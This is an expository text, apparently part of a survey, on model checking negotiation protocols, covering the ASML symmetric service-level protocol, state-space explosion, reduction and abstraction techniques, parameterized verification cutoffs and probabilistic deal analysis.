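D'Souza, Rao and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling & Verification of a Multi-Agent Argumentation System using NuSMV*, checked a protocol in which one agent makes offers to obtain resources from another. The reacting agent can accept, refuse or challenge an offer, and a challenge leads to another round. They wrote three CTL formulas meant as negations of properties they wanted. NuSMV found all three false, so they concluded that the properties held.

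This method can work in CTL because, as Rensink explains, a model that violates a CTL formula satisfies its negation, so refuting the negation of a property proves the property. In LTL, a model can violate both a formula and its negation. The price protocol violates both F deal and its negation because some runs contain a deal and others don't. Even in CTL, the negation has to apply to the whole property. The negation of "every offer eventually gets an answer" is "some offer never gets an answer". D'Souza and colleagues put the "not" further inside, and checked roughly that after every offer there comes a time when the reacting agent is not answering. Like "everyone is at home" and "nobody is at home", this formula and the property they wanted can both be false, so refuting the formula doesn't prove the property.

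In the table, *moved* means that the requested resource has changed hands, and *quiet* that there is no current challenge or argument.

| Formula they checked | What the refutation shows | Formula they needed |
|---|---|---|
| AG (offer → AF ¬(accept ∨ refuse ∨ challenge)) | On some run, the reacting agent is accepting, refusing or challenging forever after an offer | AG (offer → AF (accept ∨ refuse ∨ challenge)) |
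| AG (accept → AG ¬moved) | On some run, the resource changes hands after an acceptance | AG (accept → AF moved) |
| AG (complete → AF ¬quiet) | On some run, nobody challenges or argues after the decision | AG (complete → AG quiet) |

Each refutation concerns a single run. The second result, for example, is compatible with a model in which most accepted resources never change hands.

The refutation in the first result reveals a negotiation that doesn't end, because the reacting agent never reaches its stop state if it stays in those three states forever. D'Souza and colleagues report that their trace shows a challenge, so the negotiation may be an endless series of challenges. The formula they needed might also fail. In their pseudo-code, the reacting agent responds to an offer if it "wants to" accept, reject or challenge it, but nothing requires any of these conditions to hold.

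The three traces are still useful because they show that, in the model, an agent can challenge an offer, a resource can change hands and the arguing can stop. *A Framework for Counterexample Generation and Exploration* (2005) calls this use of counterexamples design exploration.

None of the three formulas requires the bargaining to end. The protocol forbids an agent from proposing the same deal twice, but that doesn't guarantee an end either. A deal consists of a new division of the resources and a payment, and D'Souza and colleagues define payments as real numbers. An agent can therefore offer 1, then ½, then ¼, and continue forever without repeating a deal. If payments had to be whole numbers from −100 to 100, the agents would eventually run out of deals. The printed traces have five resources, which two agents can divide in 32 ways, or 31 without the current division, so there would be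 31 × 201 = 6,231 possible deals.

Their pseudo-code doesn't enforce the rule, because it stores only what each agent is currently doing, such as offering or challenging, and not past proposals. Unlike the requirement about offered prices, this rule determines which moves are permitted, so the state has to include past proposals. Even with whole-number payments, the model would have to record whether an agent had already proposed each of the 6,231 deals, which allows up to 2^6231 combinations.

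## What did a full verification of a real negotiation protocol find?

ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon wafers. Two parts of the control software have to agree on what to do with two chucks, which hold the wafers. If both parts propose a swap, the machine swaps the chucks. If one proposes a flush instead, for example because a wafer is damaged, the other has to concede. ASML wanted a symmetric protocol, in which both parts run the same algorithm and no central component decides for them. *A Symmetric Protocol to Establish Service Level Agreements* (Groote and Willemse, 2020) reports that model checking showed every proposed design was wrong. ASML eventually adopted a protocol with a central decision-maker, which is much easier to get right.

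After so many failures, Groote and Willemse tried to prove that no symmetric protocol could work. Their attempt left one scenario open, which gave them the conditions for a working protocol. They then extended the protocol from two options to any number of ordered service levels, numbered from 0. In ASML's case, a flush is level 0 and a swap is level 1.

Unlike the price protocol, this negotiation has no turns, and neither party can quit. It also repeats forever in rounds. Each party may propose any level at any time, but within a round it can only lower its proposal. A round ends for a party when the protocol reports an agreed level to it, so one party may start the next round before the other has finished the last.

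### Inform, decide, hold

Each party remembers which levels it has put to the other in this round, the lowest level it has received, any decision it has reached, and a yes-or-no flag called *hold*. The parties send each other two kinds of message, through reliable first-in-first-out queues. An inform message carries a proposal, and a decide message announces the level on which the sender has settled. The algorithm works as follows:

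1. When a party proposes a level, the algorithm ignores the proposal unless it is lower than all that party's earlier ones and no higher than the lowest level received from the other side.
2. If the new level is below the lowest one received, the party sends an inform message. If the two are equal, the party settles on that level, sends a decide message and raises its hold flag.
3. A party that reads an inform message checks whether it has proposed the same level itself. If so, it settles on that level, sends a decide message and raises the flag. If not, it updates the lowest level received.
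4. A party that reads a decide message while its flag is down adopts the level and sends a decide message back as confirmation.
5. While its flag is up, a party discards inform messages. The other party's decide message lowers the flag.

The flag prevents proposals from one round from influencing the next. When a party settles on a level, its incoming queue may still contain proposals that the other party sent before learning of the decision. The queue preserves the order of messages, so messages ahead of the other party's decide message belong to the old round and those after it belong to the new one.

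Suppose both parties propose 1 and then 0 before either has read anything. Each reads the other's 1 first and settles on it, because it has also proposed 1. Each then discards the other's 0, reads its decide message and lowers the flag. In the price protocol, the repair for crossing messages let one party make the final decision. That isn't needed here, because a lower proposal doesn't withdraw a higher one. But this also means that a party that proposes a swap and then discovers a damaged wafer may still end up with a swap.

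### The four requirements

Groote and Willemse set four requirements:

- **I.** A party agrees only to a level that it has proposed itself in the same round.
- **II.** If a party proposes a level and only later a higher one, the round never ends with the higher one.
- **III.** In any given round, both parties agree to the same level. (This is outcome consistency, round by round.)
- **IV.** Once both parties have proposed a common level in a round, both will reach an agreement, possibly on another level. Only two things can postpone it forever: redundant proposals, or a party's failure to match the other's lowest level.

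The first three are safety properties, and IV is a liveness property. All four are written in the modal mu-calculus, a logic more expressive than LTL or CTL, which describes the actions on transitions instead of the labels on states. The formula [a]p means that p is true after every a-step from the current state, and ⟨a⟩p means that at least one a-step leads to a state where p is true. Here is requirement I, with the data types left out:

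```
∀id. νX(proposed = ∅).
     (∀l. [propose(id, l)] X(proposed ∪ {l}))
   ∧ (∀l. [agreed(id, l)] (l ∈ proposed ∧ X(∅)))
   ∧ [any other action] X(proposed)
```

X is a formula that refers to itself and carries a set called *proposed*, which starts empty. Whenever party *id* proposes a level l, the check adds l to the set. When the protocol reports an agreement on l to that party, l must be in the set, and the check then empties the set for the next round. Any other action leaves the set unchanged. The symbol ν allows X to refer to itself forever, as a safety property requires. Its counterpart μ allows this only finitely often, so something must eventually happen. Because the formula carries data, it covers every level at once, whereas the LTL formula for "a deal only at a price someone offered" needed a copy for each price.

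The printed listing of the protocol contains an error that a check of requirement I would catch. In step 4, the listing puts a party's confirmation into the queue that the party itself reads. The party would then mistake its own confirmation for a new decision and could agree to a level in the next round without having proposed anything. Presumably this is a misprint and the model that Groote and Willemse checked puts the confirmation into the correct queue.

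### Why the liveness requirement has exceptions

A simpler version of requirement IV, that a common proposal always leads to an agreement, fails because the protocol has to accept proposals at any time, including those it will ignore. After both parties have proposed 1, one of them can keep proposing 1, and each repetition leads back to the same state. The model therefore contains a cycle in which the protocol could report the agreement at any moment but never does.

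As with the contract net and NetBill, fair scheduling doesn't exclude the cycle, so the result needs an assumption about what the parties choose to do. Groote and Willemse build it into the formula. Let *a* stand for reporting the agreement and *b* for making any proposal. The core of requirement IV then has this shape:

μZ.νY.([¬(a ∪ b)]Z ∧ [b]Y ∧ ⟨¬b⟩true)

The expression ¬(a ∪ b) covers every step that is neither a report nor a proposal, such as reading a message. These steps lead to Z, which belongs to μ, so only finitely many of them can occur before the report. Proposals lead to Y, which belongs to ν, so there may be infinitely many. The last part requires that some step other than a proposal always be possible. If the parties stop proposing, the protocol can't get stuck or read messages forever, so it has to report the agreement.

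The exception for a missing match is necessary because both parties can propose the same level without producing a match. Suppose the levels are 0, 1 and 2. Party 1 proposes 2 and then 1, and party 2 reads both messages. If party 2 now proposes 2, the algorithm ignores the proposal because party 2 has already received a lower one. Both parties have proposed 2, but they won't agree until party 2 comes down to 1. If party 1 goes down to 0 in the meantime, party 2 may have to follow. A party that wants the lowest level can therefore hold out for it. This suits damaged wafers but would be an odd way to set a price.

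### Seven messages in a queue

The model doesn't limit the length of the queues, but they stay finite because a party sends only proposals lower than its previous one. With Max levels, Groote and Willemse expected a queue to hold at most Max inform messages and one decide message. That makes three messages for two levels, but the state space contained queues with seven.

A fast party can get surprisingly far ahead of a slow one. Suppose party 1 proposes 1 and then 0. Party 2 reads only the 1, proposes 1 too and announces the decision. From then on, party 2 reads nothing, and these messages from party 1 pile up in its queue:

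- From round 1, the unread 0 and party 1's confirmation of the decision. In general this is Max − 1 inform messages and one decide message, because party 2 must have read at least one proposal for the round to end.
- From round 2, proposals for 1 and 0, and then a decide message. Party 2 can make a proposal in this round without having read anything, and party 1 settles as soon as it sees a match. That makes Max + 1 messages.
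- From round 3, proposals for 1 and 0, or Max messages. Party 1 can't settle this round, because its hold flag stays up until party 2 confirms round 2, and to do that party 2 has to catch up on its reading.

The total is 3Max + 1. The wrong guess did no harm in the model, but an engineer who relied on it would have built a three-slot buffer for a queue that can hold seven messages.

### How far the verification reached

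Groote and Willemse used mCRL2, a modelling language and toolset from their own university, Eindhoven University of Technology. They generated every state for one to six levels, then shrank each state space by merging equivalent states.

| Levels | States | Transitions | States after reduction | Transitions after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 233 | 746 | 8 | 22 |
| 2 | 7.9 thousand | 38 thousand | 25 | 126 |
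| 3 | 239 thousand | 1.6 million | 66 | 482 |
| 4 | 6.7 million | 57 million | 163 | 1,550 |
| 5 | 176 million | 1.8 billion | 388 | 4.5 thousand |
| 6 | 4.4 billion | printed as 541 billion | 901 | 12.3 thousand |

The figure of 541 billion transitions can't be right. The number of transitions per state rises steadily from about 3 with one level to about 10 with five, and 541 billion would mean 123 per state. Perhaps a decimal point is missing, since 54.1 billion would give 12.3.

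Each extra level multiplies the number of states by 25 or more. Neither party ever has to wait before proposing, so many combinations of unread messages are possible. The price protocol with queues has far fewer states, even with a hundred prices, because a party that has made an offer must wait for the answer.

The protocol meets all four requirements for one to five levels and never deadlocks (reaches a state in which nothing more can happen). This covers ASML's choice between a swap and a flush, which needs only two levels. It doesn't prove that the protocol works for more than five levels. Groote and Willemse left that question open, and they think a convincing proof would have to be automatic or checked by machine. For the safety requirements, one option is to look for invariants, facts that remain true after every step. They suspect that such methods may fail for requirement IV because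 of the μ in its formula.

Nobody appears to have published a general proof since. Such a proof does exist for another algorithm from the same group, one that lets parallel programs share data. Groote and de Vink (2026), in *A Comprehensive History of μCRL and mCRL2*, recount that model checking first established that algorithm's correctness for a limited number of processes. A later proof covered any number, using the "cones and foci" method, which shows that an implementation behaves in the same way as a simpler specification. Groote and Willemse had mentioned this method as a possible inspiration for their own problem, but they couldn't apply it directly because they saw no natural specification of how the protocol should behave from the outside when the two parties may be in different rounds.

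Faster tools won't close the gap. According to Groote and de Vink, the tools can explicitly generate and reduce state spaces of up to around ten billion states. At the growth rate in the table, seven levels would need about a hundred billion. *Selective Chaining of Parameterised Boolean Equation Systems* (Booy and Willemse, 2026) presents a way to simplify the equations that mCRL2 solves to check a formula. On models of other industrial systems, this made the solving up to 25 times faster and cut memory use by a factor of up to 14. Savings of that size would allow roughly one more level.

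### A reduction that hides deadlocks

Groote and Willemse also drew reduced state spaces to see how the protocol behaves from outside. They hid the internal messages and merged states that an observer could not tell apart, so the result depends on what the observer can notice.

Under weak trace equivalence, the observer sees only sequences of visible actions, which is enough for the safety requirements. When Groote and Willemse hid everything except the reports of agreement, the diagram for two or three levels was small enough to check by eye. Each round appeared as two consecutive reports of the same level, which satisfies requirement III.

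But the same reduction can hide a deadlock. For example, in a sound protocol, a proposal might always lead to a state where the parties can agree. In a faulty version, a hidden message after the proposal leads either to such a state or to one where nothing more can happen. Both versions have the same visible sequences, "propose" and "propose, agreed", because an observer of the sound protocol also sees only "propose" until the parties agree. Weak trace equivalence therefore treats them as the same, although the faulty one can get stuck.

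In practice, Groote and Willemse saw several designs whose reduced pictures looked reasonable even though the protocols could deadlock. According to Groote and de Vink, a study of Philips's bounded retransmission protocol, which later became part of a standard for infrared remote controls, had already shown that trace-based verification can miss deadlocks.

For requirement IV, Groote and Willemse therefore used a stricter equivalence, divergence-preserving branching bisimulation. It merges two states only if the same choices remain open in both, and it distinguishes a state where hidden steps can go on forever from one where they can't. The reduced state spaces in the table come from this method. With two levels, six hidden steps remain after the reduction. In each, a party reads a message that rules out certain agreements, and a trace-based reduction would have removed all six. The stricter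 equivalence also preserves the truth of all four formulas, so Groote and Willemse could check the five-level protocol on 388 states instead of 176 million.

### Deadlocks in other negotiation protocols

Three other groups modelled service-level or bargaining protocols in SPIN. The parties in each protocol have different roles, so none of the groups faced ASML's symmetry problem.

In *Improvement of a Service Level Negotiation Protocol using Formal Verification* (2013), Chalouf, Krief and colleagues studied a request-and-response protocol that lets mobile users negotiate the quality and security of a connection. Their test scenarios couldn't cover everything, so they also used SPIN to look for deadlocks, livelocks (in which the parties keep exchanging messages without making progress), messages that arrive when the receiver has no rule for them, and parts of the protocol that no run reaches.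 According to Groote and Willemse, who summarise the study, the researchers found various deadlocks and proposed fixes.

The Simple Bilateral Negotiation Protocol is meant for buying and selling cloud services. Yaqub, Yahyapour and colleagues (2012) show in *A Protocol Development Framework for SLA Negotiations in Cloud and Service Computing* that their final version is free of deadlock, and they verify it against LTL formulas. Early versions had deadlocks and livelocks, according to Groote and Willemse. The formulas are mainly about reaching the phases of the negotiation and moving between them. The model leaves out the service levels themselves, so checking it couldn't reveal whether the parties had recorded different ones.

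Of the three, *Formal Verification of a Simple Automated Negotiation Protocol* (Dimitoglou, Duzyol and Owusu, 2006) comes closest to the price protocol. In its algorithm, buyers and sellers exchange offers and counter-offers until they agree or one side withdraws. Groote and Willemse describe the paper's SPIN model as a simulation, despite the title, and a simulation, like a test, cannot rule out a deadlock.

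Deadlock is the most common fault in these accounts, followed by livelock. Neither has much to do with prices or service levels, since Yaqub and colleagues found both in a model that had no service levels. The web-services fault from the previous section also came from the order in which messages arrived. When parties negotiate repeatedly, they may also mistake a leftover proposal for a new one, which Groote and Willemse's hold flag prevents.

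These few studies can't show how common such faults are, partly because a verification that finds nothing is less likely to be published. Groote and de Vink report that, over more than three decades of work with mCRL2 and its predecessor, modelling uncovered problems in virtually every system, distributed algorithm and protocol that they and their colleagues analysed.

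## How large a negotiation can be checked?

ASML's protocol grew from 233 states to 4.4 billion as the number of service levels rose from one to six. By contrast, the price protocol has TK + 2 states, so doubling the number of prices roughly doubles the number of states. It stays small only because the parties bargain over a single number and the rules depend on just the turn and the last offer.

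Suppose they bargain over m issues, such as price, delivery date and warranty, with K possible values each. An offer is now a package with one value for each issue, so there are K^m possible offers and the model has T × K^m + 2 states. With 20 turns and ten values per issue, five issues give 2,000,002 states. Ten issues give about 2 × 10^11, roughly twenty times as many as the mCRL2 tools can generate explicitly.

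Private information multiplies the count as well. If each party has a reservation price between 1 and 100 and the checker has to cover every combination, the 2,002 states of the one-issue model become up to 10,000 times as many. (The full factor applies if the parties may ignore their limits. If they respect them, some states drop out.)

A ban on repeating any earlier offer is worse, because it adds the set of past offers to the state. With 100 prices there are 2^100 such sets, or about 10^30. The 20-turn limit allows only 19 offers, but that still leaves about 3 × 10^21 open states.

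Finally, a seller may bargain with several buyers at once. Even if the negotiations don't affect each other, a state of the whole system consists of one state from each negotiation, so their numbers of states multiply.

| Version, with 20 turns | Number of states |
|---|---|
| One issue, 100 prices | 2,002 |
| Five issues, ten values each | 2,000,002 |
| 100 prices, two private reservation prices | up to 20,020,000 |
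| Three separate negotiations, 100 prices | about 8 billion |
| Ten issues, ten values each | about 2 × 10^11 |
| Three separate negotiations with message queues | about 2 × 10^12 |
| 100 prices, no repeated offers | about 3 × 10^21 |

### Small programs, large models

Checking takes time linear in the size of the model, though for LTL it can be exponential in the length of the formula. Lomuscio and Penczek (2007), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics*, call this "a very tractable problem" if the states are listed explicitly.

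The modeller writes a short program, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. In the NuSMV version of the price protocol, raising the highest price from 100 to 1,000,000 adds four digits to the program but multiplies the number of states by nearly 10,000.

The problem is much harder when measured against the length of the program. For systems described as parallel components, model checking is PSPACE-complete: an algorithm can solve it using memory polynomial in the length of the description, and every other problem solvable in this way reduces to it. Such an algorithm may still take a long time, because if it stores only the current state of one run, it may have to revisit the same states many times. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem, and finding one would mean that every problem in NP could also be solved in polynomial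 time. For multi-agent systems, the complexity ranges from PSPACE-complete to undecidable, according to *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga and Kim, 2023).

These are worst-case results. A negotiation usually has some regularity that a checker can use, and the remedies differ mainly in which regularity they rely on.

### Ignoring order and names

Suppose ten buyers each have an opening offer to send, and each has a separate channel to the seller. The offers can go out in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which together pass through 2^10 = 1,024 states and all end in the same state. Partial-order reduction explores only one order, which passes through 11 states. This is safe when the steps don't affect each other and the intermediate states don't differ in anything the formula mentions.

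The reduction helps little in a two-party negotiation, because usually only one party can act at any given time. It also fails if the ten buyers share one inbox, since each ordering then leaves a different queue. The reduction must also keep choices that affect the result. If the seller can either read an acceptance or quit, the checker has to try both orderings because their results differ.

Partial-order reduction normally preserves the truth of LTL formulas that don't use X, the "next" operator. The reduction skips intermediate states, which changes what comes next, so it could change the verdict on the strict requirement that a deal be at the last offer, G ((open ∧ X deal_p) → last_p). CTL formulas need a more restricted version of the reduction, which removes fewer states.

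Symmetry reduction merges states that differ only in which of several identical participants is which. If ten identical buyers can each be at one of five stages, there are 5^10 = 9,765,625 combinations. If it doesn't matter which buyer is at which stage, the checker needs to track only how many are at each, which leaves 1,001 combinations. In the contract net of Billington and colleagues, the three final states in which different bidders win would become one.

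The formula has to treat the buyers alike too. "At most one buyer has a deal" does, but "buyer 3 gets an answer" singles out one buyer. To check that requirement, the checker can track buyer 3 separately and count how many of the other nine are in each state, which gives 3,575 combinations. The symmetry disappears if the rules refer to buyers by name, for example by breaking ties in favor of the buyer with the lowest number. Different reservation prices preserve the symmetry if every buyer can have any of them, but they give each buyer more states.

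Prices can be interchangeable in the same way, so a single price was enough to check termination in the basic price protocol. Once the rules include a reservation price, prices such as 40 and 60 are no longer interchangeable.

### Storing sets instead of states

A binary decision diagram represents a whole set of states. The checker encodes each state as a string of bits, and the diagram tests the bits in a fixed order, with one branch for 0 and another for 1. Branches that continue identically share their nodes. This loses no information, so the method works for both LTL and CTL. Lomuscio and Penczek report checks on models with about 10^36 states of the dining cryptographers, a protocol that lets diners find out whether one of them paid without learning who.

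So the number of states can be a poor guide to difficulty. In the ten-issue price protocol, any package may be on the table on any turn after the first. "Anything is allowed" takes hardly any nodes to express, whether there are ten packages or ten billion. Even the ban on repeated offers is regular enough. On each turn the past offers can be any set of the right size that includes the last offer, and a diagram with at most about 200,000 nodes can represent all 3 × 10^21 open states. (The diagrams that the checker builds along the way may be larger.)

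The size of the diagram depends heavily on the order of the bits. To check outcome consistency with ten issues, the diagram compares the buyer's and seller's records of the package, each 40 bits long. If it alternates between the two records, it can compare them bit by bit, using about 120 nodes. If it reads the buyer's whole record first, it has to distinguish ten billion packages before it reaches the seller's first bit. For some rules, no order keeps the diagram small. If the parties bargain over a unit price and a quantity, and a budget limits the product, the diagram for exact multiplication grows exponentially with the number of bits in any order.

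Bounded model checking instead looks for a violation within k steps, using a satisfiability solver as the Alloy Analyzer does. Any violation it finds is genuine, but if it finds none, longer runs may still contain one.

Deadlines make this method more useful for bargaining than for most systems. In the basic price protocol with 20 turns, every run ends within 20 steps, so a check with k = 20 covers every run. With message queues, the parties send at most 19 offers between them, plus one final message each. Sending and reading each of these 21 messages takes two steps, so k = 42 is enough. The crossing acceptance and withdrawal already appear at k = 4.

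Without a deadline, the modeller needs another way to show that a bound is sufficient, which is sometimes easy. For example, the unlimited price protocol with 100 prices has 302 states, all within two steps of the start, so a bound of k = 2 is enough to check any safety property that concerns single states. Liveness properties take more work because the solver has to look for cycles.

### Acceptable or not

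Often all that matters about a price is whether each party would accept it. The modeller can then replace the offer and both reservation prices with two yes-or-no labels, "acceptable to the buyer" and "acceptable to the seller". This leaves four kinds of offer, so a model with 20 turns has 82 states instead of up to 20 million.

This is an abstraction, and unlike a decision diagram it discards information. The smaller model allows every run of the original, with the prices replaced by the labels, and some impossible ones besides. For instance, an offer acceptable to both parties may appear even when their limits are incompatible. Jamroga and Kim call such a model a may-abstraction. They prove that if a formula with only A quantifiers ("on every run") holds in the abstraction, it holds in the original, provided that it doesn't mention anything the modeller removed. For bargaining, this has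 three consequences:

- Termination carries over from the abstraction to the real protocol.
- "A deal is possible" doesn't, because the run with the deal may be one of the impossible ones.
- Outcome consistency is out of reach. If the buyer records 40 and the seller 60, and both prices are acceptable to both parties, the abstract records look the same.

A must-abstraction contains only runs that the original also has. If one of them reaches a deal, the original can reach it too, but even if they all terminate, the runs left out may not. Neither kind of abstraction is enough to verify "a deal stays possible", AG ((¬b_done ∧ ¬s_done) → EF deal), because the formula combines "every run" with "some run".

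A may-abstraction can also raise false alarms. If the modeller removes the turn number, the abstract parties can haggle forever, and the termination check fails even though the real protocol has a deadline.

Jamroga and Kim's tool removes variables from the agents' programs before the checker builds any states. They tested it on a postal voting system, in which voters request, fill in and return their ballots. In *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim, Jamroga and colleagues (2025) extended the tool to models with clocks and tried it on a simplified Estonian election. Many similar voters facing one authority resemble, in structure, many buyers facing one seller, although the voters don't bargain.

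| Study | Case | Original model | Abstract model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamroga and Kim | 6 voters, 2 candidates | 34 million states, 170 s | 207,000 states, 2 s |
| Kim and colleagues | 4 voters, 3 candidates | 79 million states, 7,113 MiB, 369 s | 400,000 states, 45 MiB, 5 s |

The reductions are large, but they allow only a few more voters. With three candidates, the postal model ran out of memory above five voters and its abstraction above eight. For the Estonian model, abstraction raised the limit from four voters to six. Each extra voter multiplied that model's states by nearly 80 without the abstraction and by about 17 with it, so abstraction slows the state explosion but doesn't eliminate it.

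Choosing what to remove takes judgement. When Kim and colleagues removed only the vote tally and the turnout, the number of states didn't change, presumably because both followed from votes that the model still stored. The best result came from removing the voting records of every voter except one, which works because the requirement concerns one voter at a time. In a negotiation with many buyers, a modeller could likewise keep a full record for only one.

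The postal study also included a requirement that fails, and abstraction saved no time in checking it. The checker could stop at the first bad state, so it found a violation in about a hundredth of a second even in models with far more than 100 million states. Faults may therefore be easy to find even in a negotiation that is much too large to verify.

Checking the parties one at a time also avoids building the product of all of them. *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2025) gives each agent a contract that lists what it may assume about the others and what it must guarantee. On two of the paper's six examples, with three agents each, this method took 329 and 439 seconds, while a check of the whole system hadn't finished after 30 minutes. Rechecking those two examples after a change to one agent took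 only 24 and 10 seconds. On three of the other four examples, the contract method was slower than checking the whole system. A failed contract doesn't prove that the system is faulty, since the contract may be too weak. The agents in these examples also share a goal, whereas a party in a bargain can safely assume little about its opponent beyond what the protocol enforces.

### Why is there no general method for any number of buyers?

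All these remedies apply to a model of fixed size. A marketplace operator would prefer a guarantee for any number of buyers, but Apt and Kozen (1986) proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a guarantee holds, even if each party has only finitely many states.

*Keeping a Crowd Safe* (Esparza, 2014) sketches a short proof that no algorithm can decide, for every protocol, whether a party in a row of some length can reach a given state. The proof uses a row of parties to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each party plays one cell of the tape. It stores the cell's symbol, whether the machine's head is there and, if so, the machine's current state. Parties exchange messages with their neighbours, so a row of N parties can carry out any computation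 that needs at most N cells. Some party in some row therefore reaches the "accept" state exactly if the machine accepts its input, and no algorithm can decide that for every machine.

The proof relies on parties knowing their neighbours, as in a supply chain where each firm bargains with its supplier and its customer. Negotiations between anonymous parties are easier to verify. *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, by Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, surveys what is decidable for each form of communication. If identical parties interact in pairs, an algorithm can decide both safety and liveness properties written in linear temporal logic. If one party can also broadcast to everyone, as an auctioneer does when closing the bidding, safety remains decidable but liveness doesn't. Even decidable properties may be impractical to check. Esparza notes that the time needed to check safety under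 broadcast grows faster than any primitive recursive function, including towers of exponentials of any fixed height.

Undecidability rules out one algorithm for all protocols. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular protocol works for any number of parties.

### When a small case settles the large ones

For some protocols, checking a small model is enough. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) defines a cutoff as a number c such that the requirement holds for c parties if and only if it holds for every larger number of parties.

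The same idea works for prices. If a run of the price protocol with queues and 100 prices ends with 40 in the buyer's record and 60 in the seller's, we can keep 40 and replace every other price in the run with 60. The result is still a legal run because no rule compares prices. It uses only two prices, and the records still differ. A violation with 40 on one side and "none" on the other also remains after the replacement. Two prices are therefore enough to check outcome consistency for any larger number, and the model shrinks from 12,926 states to 284. The argument fails if the rules forbid repeated offers, because replacing both 50 and 70 with 60 could make a legal run illegal.

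Cutoffs for the number of parties are harder to prove. Bloem and colleagues list several:

- For parties in a ring that pass round a token, such as the right to speak, the cutoff lies between 2 and 5, depending on the formula. If the token carries a value, such as the highest bid so far, the problem becomes undecidable in general.
- If a party's moves may depend on whether some other party is in a certain state, the cutoff is the number of states per party plus 2. For bidders with six states, that means checking up to eight of them.
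- If moves may depend on whether all the others are in certain states, the cutoff is twice the number of states plus 1, or 13 for the same bidders. However, a party that stays in its initial state must never block anyone. A rule that bidders may continue only when all the others have bid violates this condition.

One seller with any number of identical buyers can also have a cutoff. According to *Parameterized Model-Checking for Timed-Systems with Conjunctive Guards (Extended Version)* (2014), earlier work proved that one exists for LTL requirements on a single control process with many user processes. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (2013) proves that LTL formulas that involve a fixed number of parties and don't use the X operator have a cutoff on any family of networks, but that some families have none for a similar class of CTL formulas. "A deal stays possible"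 is a CTL requirement, so a cutoff proved for LTL doesn't cover it.

The systems in Bloem and colleagues' survey also synchronise instantly. A protocol with message queues needs its own proof, because its messages can cross, as they do in the price protocol.

Without a proof, results from checking a few sizes can't be safely extrapolated to larger ones. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) constructs a small system in which a certain state is reachable only with 16 or more processes, so checking 1 to 15 processes would miss it.

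"Verified for up to five buyers" means that every run of the model with one to five buyers meets the requirement, provided that the checker covered each of those sizes. A check with five buyers doesn't include four unless a buyer may stay out. The result doesn't cover six buyers. To go further, the modeller needs either a cutoff of at most five, proved for that form of communication and that kind of formula, or a separate proof. ASML's protocol has neither a cutoff nor a separate proof for more than five service levels.

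### Negotiations as a diagram of meetings

Esparza and Desel (2013), in *On Negotiation as Concurrency Primitive*, looked for a class of negotiations that can be checked without a large state space, rather than for shortcuts through one. Their model is a diagram of meetings. Each meeting has a fixed set of parties, who together choose one of several results, and the result determines which meetings each party is ready for next. All parties attend the first and last meetings.

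A negotiation is sound if, whatever has happened so far, the parties can still reach the end. This corresponds to the weaker version of termination, AG EF (b_done ∧ s_done). In *Negotiation as Concurrency Primitive*, Desel, Esparza and Hoffmann (2016) explain that deciding soundness is PSPACE-complete in general. But it takes only polynomial time if the negotiation is deterministic, meaning that no party is ever ready for more than one meeting at a time.

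Their algorithm simplifies the diagram until nothing more can be done. Take a buyer and a seller who meet to bargain and can make a counter-offer, agree or give up. A counter-offer leads both back to the same meeting, so the algorithm removes that loop. Agreeing and giving up both lead to the final meeting, so it merges them. The bargaining meeting now has a single result, and the algorithm can fuse it with the meeting that follows. A deterministic negotiation is sound exactly if it shrinks to a single meeting in this way. (An earlier version of the procedure for diagrams with loops, from 2014, could run forever in a special case. The corrected one takes cubic time.)

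Esparza, Kuperberg and colleagues (2017), in *Soundness in negotiations*, found an even more direct test. A deterministic negotiation is unsound exactly if its diagram contains at least one of three patterns:

- A party can reach a meeting from which it has no path to the end.
- Two parties go separate ways and end up waiting for each other at different meetings. For example, the buyer wants to settle the price with the seller first, while the seller wants to settle delivery with the buyer first.
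- There is a loop of meetings, none of which includes everyone who takes part in the loop.

The test searches the diagram without listing the combinations of places where the parties might be. If ten pairs each hold five meetings in a row, there are over 60 million combinations, but the diagram has only 52 meetings, including the first and the last.

Determinism is restrictive for a market, because a buyer who will talk to whichever of two sellers is free first is ready for two meetings at once. Esparza and colleagues show that soundness remains decidable in polynomial time if every meeting includes at least one deterministic party and the diagram has no loops. Dropping either condition makes the problem coNP-complete. A turn limit lets the modeller replace a loop with a separate copy of the meeting for each turn. The two sellers can be the deterministic parties, but then a seller who is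 waiting for the buyer can't do anything else until they meet, so the negotiation is sound only if the buyer goes back to the other seller, even just to say no.

The speed also depends on what the diagram leaves out. Meetings are instantaneous, so an acceptance and a withdrawal can't cross in transit. Every result of a meeting is always available, so incompatible reservation prices never prevent a deal. Because the algorithm merges agreeing with giving up, a negotiation in which every meeting ends in failure can still be sound.

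## Can model checking say how likely a deal is, and at what price?

The formula EF deal is true of the price protocol if at least one run contains a deal, even if real parties would almost never follow that run. To calculate how likely a deal is, a model checker needs the probability of each move. The modeller therefore replaces the free choices with probabilities, which turns the model into a Markov chain, a set of states in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one.

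The state now has to include everything that affects which moves are permitted and how likely each one is. If a seller is more likely to accept after two concessions in a row, the state has to record those concessions.

### Three turns by hand

Suppose the price protocol allows at most three turns, and the buyer opens by offering 40. The seller accepts with probability 0.3, asks for 60 with probability 0.6 and quits with probability 0.1. If the seller asks for 60, the buyer is equally likely to accept or quit.

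| Run | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The seller accepts | 0.3 | deal at 40 |
| The seller asks for 60, the buyer accepts | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | deal at 60 |
| The seller asks for 60, the buyer quits | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | no deal |
| The seller quits | 0.1 | no deal |

The probability of a deal is 0.6, and the average price of a deal is 50.

A larger model has too many runs to list, so the checker works with states. As with CTL, it can go backwards from the deals, but it gives each state a probability of reaching a deal instead of a mark. The state in which the buyer is considering 60 gets 0.5. The state in which the seller is considering 40 gets 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.6.

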